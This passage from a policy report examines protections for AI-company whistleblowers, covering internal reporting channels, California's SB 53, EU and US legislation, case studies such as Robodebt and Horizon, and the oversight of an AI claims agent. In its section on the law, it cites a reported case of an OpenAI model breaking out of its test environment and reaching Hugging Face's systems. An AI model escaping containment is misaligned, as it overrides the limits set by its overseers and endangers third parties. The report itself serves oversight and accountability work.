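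In the new policy, OpenAI put Compliance in charge of the Integrity Line and promised to check for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct case. It also told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. These changes answer part of the criticism, but Legal can still receive reports, and AIWI says it is still unclear how independent Compliance is of executives and lawyers. OpenAI has not ruled out using legal privilege to withhold discussions of a report.

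The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers. AIWI cites two figures that seem to support this advice. About 75 percent of people with successful SEC cases in 2021 had first raised the matter internally, but people who first reported internally accounted for 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC.

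The figures do not describe the same group, so the true ratio could be quite different. An employer also cannot punish a report it doesn't know about, which would make outside reporting look safer no matter who ran the internal channel. Reporting outside can also delay fixes to safety problems, because an engineer's colleagues may be able to fix a faulty test the same day, while a regulator may take months to understand it. AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, which leaves both internal and outside reporting open.

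### Whether staff know, trust and use the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies and found that many did not know of their employer's whistleblowing system or did not understand it. In its anonymous survey, one person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training, so even finding out how to report could attract attention.

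AIWI gives no sample size, and people who talk to a whistleblower organization may be unusually distrustful, so the answers show that some staff have these fears but not how many. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The institute's evidence on OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI consists of disputes, departures and leaks, and includes no such survey.

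Anthropic has disclosed one figure about the use of its reporting channel. It told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it had received no reports of RSP violations related to sabotage by its models or to the safeguards against it (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). There may have been nothing to report, but a violation that only a few employees knew about could easily go unreported, as the earlier witness calculations showed. Employees may also have raised problems in ordinary conversation, which would be a sign that the culture works but would not appear in the count.

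The Future of Life Institute lists several recent public disputes, which, like the lists of famous whistleblowers, leave out concerns that a company quietly fixed:

- **OpenAI:** In January 2026, the company fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. It cited sexual discrimination as the reason.
- **Google DeepMind:** An engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.
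- **Google:** A British sales employee claimed that she suffered retaliation for reporting a manager's sexual misconduct. A tribunal dismissed her claims, including the one about whistleblowing.
- **Meta:** An emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir about the company. She faces fines of $50,000 per breach.
- **xAI:** In July 2025, anonymous insiders told Business Insider about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train the company's chatbot. xAI had not responded publicly by late 2025.

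Only some of these cases concern AI safety, and none shows a safety report passing through an internal channel to a known result. OpenAI dismissed the executive after the objection, but the timing alone does not establish that the objection caused the dismissal. The Meta case is the clearest evidence of a company using a contract to restrict a critic, though she made her criticism in a book rather than an internal report. The institute found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral publish no whistleblowing policy, so the absence of reported retaliation is weak evidence of a good reporting system.

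Some companies may not welcome outside scrutiny of their reporting channels. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies. AIWI declined to name the company.

An outside evaluator can also question staff directly. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and to let employees see the answers. It then sought private interviews with employees who had not yet seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. METR interviewed only one person before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic had recruited volunteers through an open call on Slack, where colleagues might see who came forward, but METR could also approach other employees privately. If evaluators chose people at random and interviewed many of them,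 an employee with a concern could mention it without having volunteered to talk.

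## What the law protects

It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff could enforce the company's whistleblowing promises in court. A statute can give employees enforceable rights, but many whistleblower laws apply only to reports of illegal acts. Someone who warns about a dangerous but lawful AI system may have no protection.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. According to Bloomberg Government's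 *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of publicly traded AI companies only if they report matters such as securities fraud.

The claims handler would be better protected, at least in California. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the law. An insurer that refuses to pay valid claims is probably breaking the law, and the handler would still be protected if the agent's reading of "wear" turned out to be lawful. The law would not protect a handler who knew the reading was lawful but thought it harsh.

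Legislators can close the gap by protecting people who report dangers or by making the dangerous conduct illegal so that existing protections apply, and California has done some of both.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the only publicly known ones were OpenAI and xAI, according to the legal research institute LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Staff at a company that uses less computing power to build a dangerous model are protected only by the general law.

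Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They also may not make materially false statements about those risks. A large developer now breaks the law if it releases a model in breach of its own framework, and the law protects any employee who reports it.

SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where no law has been broken, but only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the term probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, though a court could limit it to a small team. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

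The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk". The definition, which the legal information site FindLaw reproduces, requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
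- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a person would not count, however large. An engineer who expects 49 deaths would not qualify either, and few engineers could estimate the death toll with any confidence.

A covered employee can take a report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so a protected warning may still achieve nothing.

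### The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires

Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. They must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone accused in the report (FindLaw). These updates could prevent the common failure of a warning going no further than a middle manager.

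The law does not stop a company from trying to find out who sent a report, and restricting the channel to covered employees makes the reporter easier to identify. With the eight-to-one style match from the earlier example, the person whose style fits best has a 47 percent chance of being the author if only ten people could have sent the report, but less than a 1 percent chance if 1,000 could have. Opening the channel to all staff would protect the safety team better.

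LawAI also noticed that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but "reasonable cause" to win a retaliation case. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The standard is demanding, but an employer that keeps detailed records of its staff may find it easier to meet.

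Employees can also ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues. The court must consider whether the punishment would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The judge in the Meta layoffs case, by contrast, saw no irreparable harm in most of the plaintiffs' losses.

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, which is at most 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's revenue. The cost and publicity of a lawsuit are probably a stronger deterrent.

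### New York and the European Union

Unlike SB 53, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if it threatens only one person. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes safety and transparency duties on frontier developers but has no whistleblower section. Its main effect for whistleblowers will be to let them report violations of those duties under the general law.

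The European Union's whistleblower directive covers even more people, including freelancers, volunteers, job applicants, and staff of contractors and suppliers. It protects them if they reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of EU law in one of the areas it lists, such as product safety or data protection. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating it. They can report to their employer or straight to a public authority. They can also go public if earlier reports led to no appropriate action, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

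If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons for the action that caused the harm. Unlike an employee under SB 53, the reporter doesn't need to produce evidence connecting the harm to the report.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of that Act, and has applied since August 2, 2026. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models, including risks to public health and safety. A model falls in this group by default if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that ignores a serious danger in such a model may therefore be breaking the law.

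The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Bommasani and colleagues note that people can complain about other AI systems to a national market surveillance authority.

### The bills before Congress

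The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, would be the first federal whistleblower law for AI. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for other industries, including nuclear energy in 1978 (Princeton CITP, *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*). The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from going to the government (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025).

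The bill before the U.S. Congress would protect reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and a company's failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had made no final decision after 180 days, the worker could sue the employer in federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

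As of August 3, 2026, both versions of the bill had been introduced but had gone no further, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). In June, Senators Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

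Section 113 of the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* copies much of S. 1792 but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the law for federal employees, which covers warnings of substantial and specific dangers. If courts applied that clause to private companies, section 113 would offer more protection than S. 1792, because it would cover warnings of danger no matter how the company had responded. But Congress wrote the federal employee law for government staff, so an AI company could argue that the reference to it does not protect the company's workers.

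In July, the draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Steptoe's detailed summary of the bill mentions no whistleblower protections, so the sponsors may have dropped section 113. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action.

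| | Who has protection | What they can report | Main remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Injunction, damages, legal fees | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Illegal acts; substantial and specific dangers | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | In force |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | Compensation and interim relief under national law | In force |
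| S. 1792 | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Federal violations; dangers the company mishandles; theft risks | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Introduced |
| Section 113 | Same as S. 1792 | Federal violations; perhaps dangers | Same as S. 1792 | Discussion draft |

A federal law could also take protection away. The Great American AI Act would block states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but it would not affect generally applicable laws. California's general whistleblower law would therefore survive, but SB 53's whistleblower section might not, because it applies only to frontier developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also override state AI laws.

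### Gaps in S. 1792

AIWI supports S. 1792 but wants Congress to strengthen it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that an employer could cite almost any response as a defense.

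The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is a violation. But the wording might also leave the earliest and most useful warning the least protected, because the first person to notice a danger and tell a manager can't yet claim that the company failed to respond. Deleting the phrase would fix this.

The bill also leaves out many people who test AI models. It protects independent contractors hired by a developer, but employees of outside evaluation organizations generally have no employment relationship with the developer. If such an employee reports that the developer published only favorable test results, the developer could end the organization's access to its models without violating the bill. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

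They also found that the bill would not protect people who report violations of state AI laws, help a colleague make a report, or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. An engineer at the insurer would need protection for refusing if an executive told them to make the claims agent reject valid claims.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. It is unsettled whether "back pay" includes shares an employee has not yet earned. If it covered only cash, double back pay would give a dismissed engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, about the same as full pay. That could still fall far short for someone whose shares had multiplied in value.

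Workers on visas may lose the right to stay in the country long before they win a case. Four of the employees in the Meta lawsuit faced this risk. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending. They also recommend interim court orders, which SB 53 already allows, and fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue.

Another of their proposals would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. An employee who expected to lose their job could exploit this by filing a report first, but an employer with documented reasons for the dismissal could rebut the presumption.

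### Arguments against broader protection

Bommasani and colleagues identify drawbacks of broader protection. Reports can reveal trade secrets or information that helps someone attack an AI system. Protecting contractors and other outsiders may also require developers to set up additional reporting channels and legal arrangements for them.

The concern about secrets is strongest for public disclosure. A regulator can keep a report confidential, but nobody can recall instructions for stealing a model once they are online. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only if other routes had failed or seemed futile or unsafe, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They would never protect public disclosure of classified information. These limits answer much of the concern, though a person who wrongly thinks a danger is imminent could still publish something harmful.

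Broader protection might also bring more unfounded reports. LawAI sees one advantage in SB 53's narrow coverage, since the people responsible for safety are likely to send better-informed warnings. But a rule that protects only experts would exclude people like the claims handler, who noticed a fault without knowing how the software worked. Requiring a reasonable belief seems a better filter because it excludes baseless accusations without limiting protection to certain jobs. Regulators would still need enough staff to sort through the reports.

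### A contractor who reports a lawful danger

Suppose a freelance tester finds that a new model gives expert help to someone planning to poison a city's water supply. The company decides to release the model anyway, and it appears to have followed its published framework and every applicable rule. The tester tells a government authority, and the company ends the contract.

In California, the tester probably has no protection as a whistleblower. SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law both cover only employees, and the general law also requires a suspected violation. If the tester had worked full-time for the company on a long contract, a court might treat them as an employee. They would then have to show that they were responsible for safety risks and reasonably believed that more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury. New York's general whistleblower law would probably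 protect the tester without requiring any of these conditions.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers freelancers, so the tester's protection depends on what they report. A company that releases a highly capable model with a known danger of this kind may be violating its duty to reduce systemic risks, even if it thinks it has complied. The directive would protect the tester if they reasonably believed the company was violating this duty, but not if they accepted that it had broken no rule. A warning before release might not be covered, because the AI Act largely exempts testing at that stage. National laws can be broader. France, for example, also protects people who report a threat to the general interest.

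S. 1792 offers the tester no protection unless Congress passes it. If it became law, it would probably protect the tester, because it covers independent contractors and the decision to release the model would be good evidence that the company had not responded appropriately.

If the tester instead worked for an outside evaluation firm, S. 1792 would probably not restrain the developer. The EU directive would still cover the tester. It also forbids retaliation against the tester's firm, so the developer could not lawfully cancel the firm's contract as punishment.

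### Laws that limit monitoring

American law limits workplace monitoring mainly by protecting workers who act together. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees join with colleagues to improve their pay or working conditions, with or without a union, and bars employers from spying on them for doing so. It therefore offers more protection to Meta's staff, who petitioned against keystroke recording, than to the claims handler, who is warning about harm to customers. Three handlers who complained together that their speed targets left no time to check the agent's decisions would have a better case. The Act does not cover independent contractors or supervisors.

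In 2022, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, proposed treating monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would discourage a reasonable employee from activity the Act protects. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring of communications such as email. New York employers must also get a written acknowledgment from each new employee. The handler learns from these notices that messages leave a record, but the laws don't restrict what the insurer does with it. A notice could even discourage the handler from writing by making the risk more visible.

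Two bills in Congress would go further. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying predominantly on automated systems for decisions about workers and let workers opt out of management by software. The Right to Override Act would protect healthcare professionals who override an AI system's recommendation. Steptoe listed both as introduced in August 2026. A version of the Right to Override Act for insurance could stop the insurer from punishing a handler for overruling the claims agent.

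European workers can generally obtain a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them, which may help them prove retaliation. From December 2027, employers in the EU must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under the guidelines, software may analyze a call transcript for signs that a claims handler is angry about a rejected claim, but may not analyze the sound of the handler's voice for the same purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the ban more broadly. For now, the ban does not stop an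 employer from searching written messages for signs of discontent, though data protection law may.

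## Why warnings about automated systems went unheard

The law can protect the claims handler's job without ensuring that anyone corrects the claims agent. In Australia, Britain and the Netherlands, people warned for years about systems that wrongly accused the public, or the people running post offices, of owing money. Official inquiries later traced many of those warnings, showing at which of the four stages (noticed, voiced, received and acted on) they failed.

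### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used a largely automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover suspected welfare overpayments. By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight. The scheme instead took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office and, unless the person supplied other details, spread it evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year.

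Suppose a student earned $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the $19,500 over 26 fortnights gives $750 per fortnight. The student would seem to have hidden $750 of income in every fortnight on benefits, and would receive a demand for repayment.

Human staff had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. People had to disprove debts that were often years old. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact in early trials, so the department could have predicted that it would use averaging for most people.

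The first warnings came before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that in November 2014, David Mason of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, called the method "flawed" because it did not follow the law. The department's lawyers had similar doubts. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the version that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

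Cabinet never received the warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal.

Front-line staff noticed the fault once they had to work with it. In early 2016, a compliance officer named Colleen Taylor wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". A year later, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote directly to Campbell that someone had misled her. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions, according to The Canberra Times. She retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change.

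Taylor did what a manager could reasonably ask of her. She raised the matter internally, explained it clearly and, when that failed, took it to the head of the department. The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of civil servants, later found that Campbell had failed to respond sufficiently to some whistleblower complaints in early 2017, and that she had created and allowed a culture that prevented the department from properly considering problems with the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no corrupt conduct by Campbell.

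Outside checks failed too. A tribunal overturned some individual debts because averaging could not prove the money was owed. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers used this report to answer critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. Wilson had emailed her own concerns about the "smoothing process" in January 2015, but that did not make her an ally of later critics. The commission said it had too little admissible evidence to refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution.

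In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that income averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalized or act on it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that departments finalize such drafts within three months or record why they had not.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after Mason's email. It did so after two court challenges and advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

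### Horizon

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the UK Post Office from around 2000. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, make up the shortfalls, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

About 1,000 people were prosecuted, and only 50 to 60 of them avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Thousands more were wrongly suspended or lost their contracts, and the official inquiry counted 13 suicides.

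Subpostmasters were the first to notice the problem, because the figures on the screen did not match the cash in the safe. Many called the Post Office's helpline and were told that nobody else had the problem. No single branch could show otherwise, because only the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare branches. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu also controlled important technical evidence on which prosecutions depended.

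Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the inquiry, was satisfied that some employees of both organizations knew that the version of Horizon introduced in 2010 sometimes showed illusory gains and losses (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Introduction*). He was more cautious about the original version, writing that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or, at the very least, should have known" that it could make such errors (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*).

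The subpostmasters' complaints failed at the fourth stage. The Post Office received them and pursued the people who complained. Its current chair, Nigel Railton, has admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*).

It is harder to say what happened to the knowledge inside the two organizations. "Should have known" could describe an executive who ignored a warning or one whose staff never gave it. Volume 1 of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025) lists what executives knew, and when, as a separate topic in the inquiry's plan. Participants learned that the rest of the report was highly unlikely to appear before September 2026 (Post Office Scandal, *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*).

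### The Palmen memo

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. It also investigated whole groups of parents when it suspected a childcare agency of fraud. Officials stopped the parents' benefits and demanded large repayments, often without evidence that a particular family had done anything wrong. The wider scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents.

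Sandra Palmen, who advised the benefits office on legal and technical questions, examined one of these group investigations, CAF 11 Hawaii. In a memo dated March 13, 2017, she sharply criticized the office's conduct and advised it to compensate the parents. The office did not follow her advice, according to the record of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

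The memo reached people who could act on it. The government later told the Tweede Kamer that the benefits office's management team had discussed it in 2017. In 2020, a colleague checking a draft audit report commented that the office had rejected the proposal to stop CAF 11. The comment appears in PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021), an investigation the prime minister had promised parliament. The benefits director apparently chose to wait for an investigation by the National Ombudsman rather than take the memo to the head of the tax authority.

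The matter came up again in June 2019. According to an MP's speech in the Tweede Kamer, the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, told the cabinet he would admit that the tax authority had acted unlawfully, but his letter to parliament a week later did not use the word "unlawful". Officials kept no minutes of that month's meetings, only lists of action points. PwC could not establish how far top officials and politicians were involved in deciding what to do about the memo.

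Parliament received part of the memo on October 20, 2020, more than three and a half years after it was written, and all of it on December 4 (*Aanbieding onderzoek PwC*, 2021). A later state secretary agreed that acting on the memo at once could have prevented much misery (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). In late 2024, Palmen herself became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

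This is a clear example of managers rejecting an expert's warning, but it is less informative about automation than the other two cases because Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated a group of families, not about the risk-scoring model.

### A current dispute over aged care

Australian assessors who visit older people at home enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns each person to one of eight funding levels for home support. The health department says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site.

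A staff guide from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the result, but they have been unable to do so since November 1, 2025. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove this discretion (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). The guide therefore appeared about a year after that decision.

Assessors and other experts objected. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that some assessors say they feel "handcuffed". Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions (HelloCare (2026)). In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned*, two experienced assessors who quit told Egan (2026) about poor training and unrealistic workloads, which suggests that the algorithm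 is not the only problem.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing knew about the dispute. Its *Documents related to the integrated assessment tool* (2026) includes an email from February 20, marked as highly important, with the subject "Dot points on override". That month, the minister told parliament that the algorithm did not replace assessors. By June, the government had offered an administrative fix but had not restored the override.

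Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59 percent of those they ruled on. This is not the tool's error rate, because people mostly request a review when they think a decision is wrong, and reviewers may have had new information. But there may be no better figure, because the outlet also reports that the government never trialled the algorithm before introducing it.

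It is reasonable to limit overrides, because two assessors may judge the same person differently and the tool is supposed to make decisions consistent across the country. But overrides can also help the department find faulty rules. If assessors in many regions kept raising the funding level for people with dementia, the department would have reason to suspect the rule. Since November 2025, it has had to learn of such problems from complaints, reviews and resignations.

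The Commonwealth Ombudsman has opened an investigation, and on August 19, 2026, the Senate backed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to People with Disability Australia. No inquiry has yet established how many people received too little care.

### Silence or a refusal to listen

| Case | Early warning | Where it failed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, policy advice | November 2014 | Received: the Cabinet proposal left it out | Government ended the practice after 5 years |
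| Robodebt, front-line staff | Early 2016 | Acted on | Government ended the practice after almost 4 years |
| Horizon, subpostmasters | Early 2000s | Acted on | High Court confirmed the faults in 2019 |
| Palmen memo | March 2017 | Acted on | Parliament saw part of it after 3 years and 7 months |
| Aged care tool | By February 2026 | Acted on, so far | Unresolved in August 2026 |

Most of the documented warnings failed because the people who received them did not act, so better protection for the people who raised them would not have been enough. Taylor signed her emails, and managers knew who Palmen was and what she thought.

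However, the evidence probably understates how often staff kept quiet, because an inquiry can find the email that Taylor sent but not the ones her colleagues decided against writing. Johnson (2023) reports that some front-line staff gave evidence to the Royal Commission only anonymously because they feared repercussions. If they were afraid to speak to an official inquiry after the scheme had ended, others had probably said nothing while it was running. The head of the main public service union said that managers had threatened some of those who spoke up.

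Warnings also stopped with managers, who had to decide, like the staff who first raised them, whether to tell the next person. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, places much of the blame for the scheme's illegality on heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's doubts. If a warning has to get past four managers and each passes on 70 percent of what they hear, only 24 percent of warnings reach the top. A junior lawyer may then believe the minister refused to listen to a warning that the minister never received.

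Some warnings may have been lost without anyone rejecting them. One official under investigation received an average of 4,000 emails a month, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). That is about 190 per working day, which would take more than three hours to read at a minute each. Junior staff sometimes forwarded important messages without saying why they mattered, then took silence as approval. An AI assistant that picked out warnings could have helped, but not with managers who preferred not to know.

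Some managers seemed to prefer not to receive warnings in writing. The commission criticized officials who wrote "we need to discuss" or "I need to brief in person" so that they could later deny knowing about a problem. Deniability, which can protect people who report problems, here protected the people who were supposed to respond. If AI systems record and search everything, senior staff may have even more reason to keep bad news out of writing.

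These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they don't show how often organizations ignore warnings. Investigators also know which warnings turned out to be right, while a manager at the time may have had dozens of other complaints, some of them mistaken. That is a better excuse for missing the first warning about averaging than for ignoring lawyers, tribunals and front-line staff who all made the same point.

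### Trust in the computer

The Horizon case is the clearest example of people using trust in a computer's output to dismiss complaints. According to the inquiry, as quoted by RTÉ, the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while prosecuting subpostmasters. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which the accused rarely had access to.

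Under Robodebt, the department trusted the calculated figure over welfare recipients who could not produce old payslips. But it answered critics mainly by claiming that averaging was a long-standing and lawful practice, rather than that computers are infallible. In the Dutch case, the published records do not suggest that anyone cited the risk-scoring model as a reason to reject Palmen's memo. In Australian aged care, the rules make the algorithm's result final whether or not assessors trust it.

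An organization can ignore a warning about software for ordinary reasons, such as money already promised in a budget or the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. Robodebt's expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so agreeing with Taylor would have meant giving up much of those savings.

None of these systems used a modern language model, and a fault in one that did could be harder to demonstrate. Taylor could use a payslip and simple arithmetic to show that averaging was wrong. The claims handler would have to dispute a plausible written explanation for each rejection, and the agent might give a different answer if someone ran the same claim again.

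## How people who oversee AI can object safely

Suppose the insurer makes the claims handler an overseer who approves or overrides each of the agent's rejections before the letter goes out. The insurer still wants claims settled quickly, and it logs every override.

Even a handler who isn't afraid to object may have too little time to do the job well. Suppose that approving a file takes one minute and checking it properly takes ten. In a seven-hour day, a handler with 40 files can check all of them. A handler with 120 files can check only about 33 and has to approve the other 87 on trust.

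Judging overseers by how often they agree with the agent would penalize those who catch its errors. If the agent is wrong in 5 percent of files, an overseer who judges every file correctly agrees with it 95 percent of the time, while one who approves everything agrees 100 percent of the time.

The overseer may also take the blame when the agent fails. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) cites M. C. Elish's work on the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. If a customer later proves that a pipe burst, the insurer can blame the handler who approved the rejection of the claim.

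### How well people overrule a machine

Most studies of people working with AI are short laboratory experiments that do not focus on oversight, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). The field evidence is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer.

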